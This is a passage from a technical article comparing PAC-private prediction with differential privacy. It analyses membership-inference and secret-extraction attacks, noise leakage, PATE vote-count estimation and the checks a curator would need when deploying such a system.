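A fully memorised record splits the vote evenly and so receives the most noise, and the results fit that prediction fairly well. At 2⁻¹⁶ nats the advantage was too small to distinguish from zero, so someone who saw the secret token would have learnt practically nothing about whether the record was in the secret subset.

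But at 2⁻¹⁶, the service still produced the token in 49 to 51% of trials when the secret subset contained the record, and in about 51% when it did not. Without noise, a secret model not trained on the record would almost never have produced the token. The noise hid membership by making such a model produce the secret token as often as one that had memorised it.

Each of these trials released only one token. If the models split in the same way at every step of a ten-token secret, the whole secret would come out about once in a thousand attempts, so an attacker who kept asking could still obtain it. The list of public candidates blocked some secrets completely, because planted tokens outside the 200 most likely could never appear, but a common name or number could be on the list.

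Ginart and colleagues ran a similar test and got different results. They fine-tuned GPT-2 on sentences that each contained a secret number and asked it to complete "My number is:". Without protection, at least 90% of its answers were real secrets. SubMix stopped the attack even at ε = 100, which is far too high to give a meaningful privacy guarantee.

When their models disagree, SubMix relies on the public model, which was not trained on the secret, while the PAC-private curator picks almost at random among the private models' votes. Overlapping subsets increase the risk of leaking content because a secret from one record can get more votes. It can get at most one vote from PATE's 250 teachers, but 64 of 128 votes when each record is used to train half the models.

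## What is kept secret, and what can the noise itself reveal?

The planted secret kept appearing because PAC-private prediction protects only one fact, which subset of the pool the curator used for training. In the PAC game, the attacker starts with the whole pool, including the record under attack, and has to guess which subset was drawn at random. Differential privacy instead protects whether a person's record is in the data at all, no matter what the attacker knows about everyone else.

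That draw usually exists only to make the guarantee possible. A hospital that wanted the most accurate model would train on all its patients, and it leaves out a random half so that the choice of half can be kept secret. Hiding the draw still protects patients to some extent, because if a record noticeably changed the secret model's released answers, those answers would reveal whether the model was trained on it. But the guarantee doesn't limit how much a record can change the answers through the noise, which the curator sets using all 128 models.

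### Noise that depends on everyone in the pool

Suppose a service predicts whether a drug will help, and it was trained on a pool of patients who all have the same rare disease. The drug helped one patient but failed in everyone like her. If her record is not in the pool, all 128 models answer "no" for her case, so the service always does too. If her record is in the pool and the models memorise it, 64 of them answer "yes". At 2⁻³² nats per answer, the service then returns "yes" and "no" about equally often.

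An attacker who asks 20 times will almost certainly see both answers, since the chance of 20 identical ones is about two in a million. The attacker then knows that she is in the pool and therefore has the disease. The PAC guarantee has still held throughout. The curator has counted about five billionths of a nat of leakage, and nobody can guess with more than 50.005% accuracy whether the secret subset contains her record.

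The attacker must know that models trained without her would agree. Differential privacy allows for an attacker who has every other record and could train those models to check. Nissim and colleagues ruled out this kind of leak with their median example in 2007.

A tighter budget can make the leak worse. When the vote is 127–1 and the budget is 2⁻⁴ nats, 20 answers to the same question agree about 64% of the time, so the single dissenter often goes unnoticed. At 2⁻³² nats, the answers are practically coin flips and the dissent is obvious. Publishing the noise level would reveal even more, because in a vote between two labels, anyone who knows the budget can work out the split from the noise variance. Zhu and colleagues point out that disclosing the noise distribution does not weaken the guarantee about the subset.

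Databases have the same problem. In the system that Battiston and colleagues built, the pool is the protected table, such as a list of customers. For a query that computes a total, the probability of a blank answer is the share of the 64 subsets that contain no matching row. If nobody in the database matches the query, the answer is always blank. If exactly one person matches, it is blank half the time. A single non-blank answer therefore proves that the database contains a match, although it reveals nothing about which subset the system used.

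The size of the noise can also reveal an amount. If a total depends on one customer, it equals that customer's spending on half of the subsets and zero on the other half. At a budget of 1/128 nats, the standard deviation of the noise is four times the spending, which is $400 for a customer who spent $100 and $4 million for one who spent $1 million. An answer of $3 million would rule out the customer who spent $100.

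Battiston and colleagues add checks that the mutual-information bound does not require. Their system rejects queries that return protected columns directly or group results by them. While running a query, it also stops with an error if many rows went into a total but about half of the subsets received none of them, which suggests that all the rows belong to one customer. By that description, a total based on a single row would pass this check.

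### If the attacker already knows the pool

The usual reply is that none of this tells the attacker anything new, because the definition assumes the attacker knows the pool. Xiao and Devadas add that a less informed attacker can only do worse. In their example, a user picks 1,000 pictures at random from a collection of cat pictures and releases something computed from them. If someone who has the whole collection can't tell which pictures the user picked, someone who has to search all the cat pictures in the world has even less chance.

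This is true of the attacker's final success, but it does not limit how much the attacker learns. An attacker who thinks a patient has a 1% chance of being in the pool gives her a 0.5% chance of being in the secret subset. If the service's answers then reveal that she is in the pool, the 0.5% rises to 50%. The attacker still knows no more than the fully informed attacker in the definition, but is now a hundred times more confident that the hospital trained on her record. Xiao and Devadas acknowledge that their framework cannot measure how much a lack of knowledge hinders an attacker.

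The assumption that the pool is known suits some deployments. If the pool consists of published company accounts, anyone can look up the records, and the owner may only want to hide which ones were used to train the model. The assumption does not suit a pool where being listed is sensitive. *Why Does Differential Privacy with Large ε Defend Against Practical Membership Inference* (2024) gives the example of genomic datasets that contain only people with a particular diagnosis, so knowing that someone is in the data reveals the diagnosis.

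The assumption also fails when an attacker knows who is in the pool but not what their records contain. In the drug example, an attacker who already knew the patient was in the pool could still learn from the unexpected "yes" that the drug had worked for her.

Differential privacy also assumes an attacker who may seem implausibly well informed, knowing every record but one. It does so to be safe against weaker attackers too. Ted remarks in the blog post *Why not differential privacy?* that anyone who knows everybody else in a database probably has direct access to it, which leaves little to protect. Differential privacy still protects the one record the attacker lacks. The PAC definition gives the attacker that record as well, so it doesn't protect the record's contents.

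### What an average allows

Even when the secret is the choice of subset, the two guarantees treat rare failures differently. Mutual information is an average, so a small budget can permit an occasional complete disclosure. For example, a service might reveal one person's membership with probability q and otherwise reveal nothing. Membership is a fair coin toss, which carries ln 2 ≈ 0.693 nats of information, so this service leaks q · ln 2 nats on average.

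Zhu and colleagues match a total budget of about 0.111 nats to differential privacy at ε = 1. Dividing 0.111 by 0.693 gives q = 16%, so the budget would permit full disclosure in about one case in six. An attacker who guessed blindly in the other cases would be right 58% of the time overall, well below this budget's 73.1% limit.

This service would satisfy (ε, δ)-differential privacy only if q were tiny. It never announces that the record is present when the record is absent, so the probability of that announcement when the record is present can be at most e^ε · 0 + δ = δ. Revealing the whole subset leaks ln 128 ≈ 4.85 nats, so the same reasoning shows how often each guarantee would allow that.

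| Guarantee | One person's membership revealed | Whole subset revealed |
|---|---|---|
| PAC, 0.111 nats in total | 16% | 2.3% |
| PAC, a million answers at 2⁻³² nats | 0.034% | 0.005% |
| Differential privacy, ε = 1, δ = 10⁻⁵ | 0.001% | 0.001% |

The bound permits these figures, but nobody has shown that the Gaussian mechanism discloses membership in this way, and in many cases it cannot disclose nearly that much. If the curator used all 0.111 nats on one answer about a fully memorised record, with a 64–64 vote, someone who saw only the released label could be at most 68% sure of that person's membership. Even an attacker who saw the whole noisy vote would become 99% sure only about five times in a million.

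A single dissenter is riskier. With the same budget and a 127–1 vote, the noise has a standard deviation of only 0.26. In one draw out of 128, the secret model is the dissenter, and the noisy vote then usually reveals this. An informed attacker who saw that vote would have about a 0.6% chance overall of becoming 99% sure of the entire secret subset. But users see only the label, and a sensible curator would never use so large a budget for one answer. At 2⁻³² nats per answer, an attacker could reach such certainty only over a huge number of answers. Still, Gaussian noise alone does not protect against rare disclosures the way a small δ does.

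### What a matching ε compares

Zhu and colleagues say that the two kinds of privacy "differ semantically" and give equivalent values of ε as a familiar reference. To find them, they use the fact that (ε, δ)-differential privacy limits the accuracy of membership inference to

1 − (1 − δ)/(1 + e^ε),

when a blind guess is right half the time. They calculate the PAC limit for a given budget and look for the ε that gives the same percentage. At ε = 1 that is 73.1%, and the 51.08% limit after a million answers at 2⁻³² nats corresponds to ε ≈ 0.04.

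The match is therefore in the highest average accuracy of one attack. Differential privacy also limits the attacker's confidence after seeing any particular output to roughly 73.1%, apart from the failures that δ allows. Under PAC privacy, some outputs could make the attacker certain as long as others revealed little.

The two guarantees also diverge when the attacker's initial odds of guessing correctly change. Consider again an attacker who must pick a record's true value from a hundred equally likely candidates. Ignoring δ, differential privacy at ε = 1 limits the success rate to 2.7%. A mutual-information budget of 0.111 nats alone limits it to 8.5%, more than three times as high, although the two guarantees set exactly the same limit for guessing membership.

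PAC privacy can give groups a stronger guarantee than differential privacy. Its budget covers the whole subset, so 0.111 nats limits the chance of identifying everyone's membership at once to 7.8%, compared with 0.8% for a blind guess. Differential privacy protects one person at a time, and its ε grows in proportion to group size. For ten people, ε = 1 becomes ε = 10, which lets an output change the odds by a factor of up to about 22,000.

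Xiao and Devadas prove that differential privacy implies a form of PAC privacy. If a procedure on n records satisfies ε-differential privacy, it leaks at most ½ε²n² nats about them. But with 25,000 records and ε = 1, this bound is over 300 million nats, far too high to limit any attack. They also note that PAC privacy does not generally imply differential privacy, so a curator who reports "equivalent to ε = 0.04" has not shown that the service satisfies differential privacy at any ε.

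### Teacher votes leak too

Systems with differential privacy also produce by-products that depend on private data. One is the ε that PATE calculates from the teachers' votes. Papernot and colleagues add noise to this ε before releasing it. The vote counts are harder to protect. *In Differential Privacy, There is Truth* (Wang, Schuster and colleagues, 2022) shows that someone who repeatedly asks PATE the same question can estimate how many teachers voted for each label. This works because the noise sometimes makes other labels win, and how often each one wins depends on the votes. If there were no noise, PATE would always answer with the label that got the most votes, and the other counts would stay hidden. More noise generally made the estimates more accurate.

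In simulated attacks within the privacy budgets used by Papernot and colleagues, the estimates misplaced about 11% of the votes on average for handwritten digits and 5% for house numbers. The test covered only 15 vote counts from each dataset. Under PATE's accounting, the attacker's questions often used little of the privacy budget, so a tighter budget would not reliably stop the attack.

These counts can reveal something about the person the question is about. Wang and colleagues trained 250 models to predict income from census records, after removing the columns on education. The models disagreed more about people with PhDs, who made up about 1% of the data. On a test set with equal numbers of people with and without PhDs, guesses that someone had a PhD, based on low agreement, were right 75% of the time. Low agreement could also flag members of other small groups, which appear too rarely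 in the data for the models to learn consistent patterns.

None of this violates differential privacy, which protects the training records, not the person whose details a user submits. One training record can change at most one teacher's vote, so even an attacker who recovers the counts learns little about any record.

The scheme of Zhu and colleagues lacks that protection, since one record can change up to 64 of the 128 votes. If repeated answers expose the votes, they can reveal facts about people in the pool as well as the person in the query. On very tight budgets, users can hardly tell how many votes each of two labels received, but they can tell whether both received some, which may be enough to reveal private information, as the drug example showed.

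Wang and colleagues warn that storing the first answer and repeating it is not a reliable defence for PATE either. They also suggest using models that work equally well for all subgroups, since agreement would then no longer distinguish minorities. Nobody yet has a reliable way to build such models.

### Attacks other than membership inference

Because the curator chooses from a known list of 128 subsets, a blind guess at the whole training set has a 1 in 128 chance of being right, or 0.78%. If the curator could choose any subset of the 50,000 records, such a guess would have no realistic chance. Zhu and colleagues prove that no attack has a lower starting success rate if identifying the secret subset counts as success. The table compares their limits after a million answers.

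| Budget per answer | Guessing one person's membership | Guessing the whole subset |
|---|---|---|
| 2⁻²⁰ | 100% | 32.55% |
| 2⁻²⁴ | 67.09% | 5.42% |
| 2⁻²⁸ | 54.31% | 1.66% |
| 2⁻³² | 51.08% | 0.98% |

Zhu and colleagues point out that an attacker who doesn't know the list has a much lower starting rate. The low percentages in the last column depend on what counts as success.

Zhu and colleagues count model extraction as successful only if the attacker's copy matches the secret model exactly, so the attacker's chance of success before seeing any answers is 1 in 128 when all the models differ. But an attacker may be satisfied with a model that works equally well. The student model that Zhu and colleagues trained on the service's answers was more accurate than the service, and their definition would still count it as a failed extraction.

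Their definition of reconstructing a training example has a similar limitation. The attacker names a record and wins if the secret subset contains it. An informed attacker can name any record in the pool and be right half the time. A limit slightly above 50% therefore restricts how well the attacker can identify which known records the curator used, but it does not ensure that the service will keep the text of an unknown record secret. Zhu and colleagues also describe a version that counts an approximate copy as success, but the curator would have to work out the attacker's starting success rate separately for each pool.

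### What a deployment would have to check

Before relying on the guarantee, a curator has to decide what counts as one record. Suppose a patient has ten hospital visits and the curator assigns each visit to subsets separately. The chance that each of the 128 subsets contains at least one of the visits is then about 88%. The models could all learn something about the patient and agree on it, so the curator would add no noise. Battiston and colleagues avoid this in their database by sampling whole customers, so all of a customer's orders go into the same subsets.

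Retraining can bring back the problem of repeated draws. If a hospital draws a new subset each year, about 97% of the patients who stay in the pool for five years will have been in at least one training subset. Under the composition theorem, the curator can do better by keeping the old assignments and the same secret choice, and by carrying the attacker's updated probabilities and the privacy budget already used over to the new models.

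The curator must also control every other release that depends on the secret subset. Even the average age of its patients could help an attacker identify the subset, so the average would need noise and a share of the same privacy budget. Ted warns that privacy definitions that assume limited background knowledge can fail when an attacker combines two releases or knows slightly more than expected. The method of Zhu and colleagues addresses the problem of combined releases for answers from one service. The curator also draws the subset at random, which makes attackers uncertain about it without the curator having to guess what they know. But outside information about the draw can still weaken the protection. Xiao and Devadas show how to recalculate the bound for an attacker with extra knowledge, if the curator can specify that knowledge.

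Outsiders cannot tell from the answers whether the curator drew the subset at random, trained each model only on its own subset and added the right noise. *PAC to the Future* (2026) proposes zero-knowledge proofs for PAC-private systems. Such a proof lets a server show that it carried out a computation correctly without revealing the secret data. The people in the pool would still need to be told what the pool is, because even a service that follows every step correctly can reveal that they are in it.
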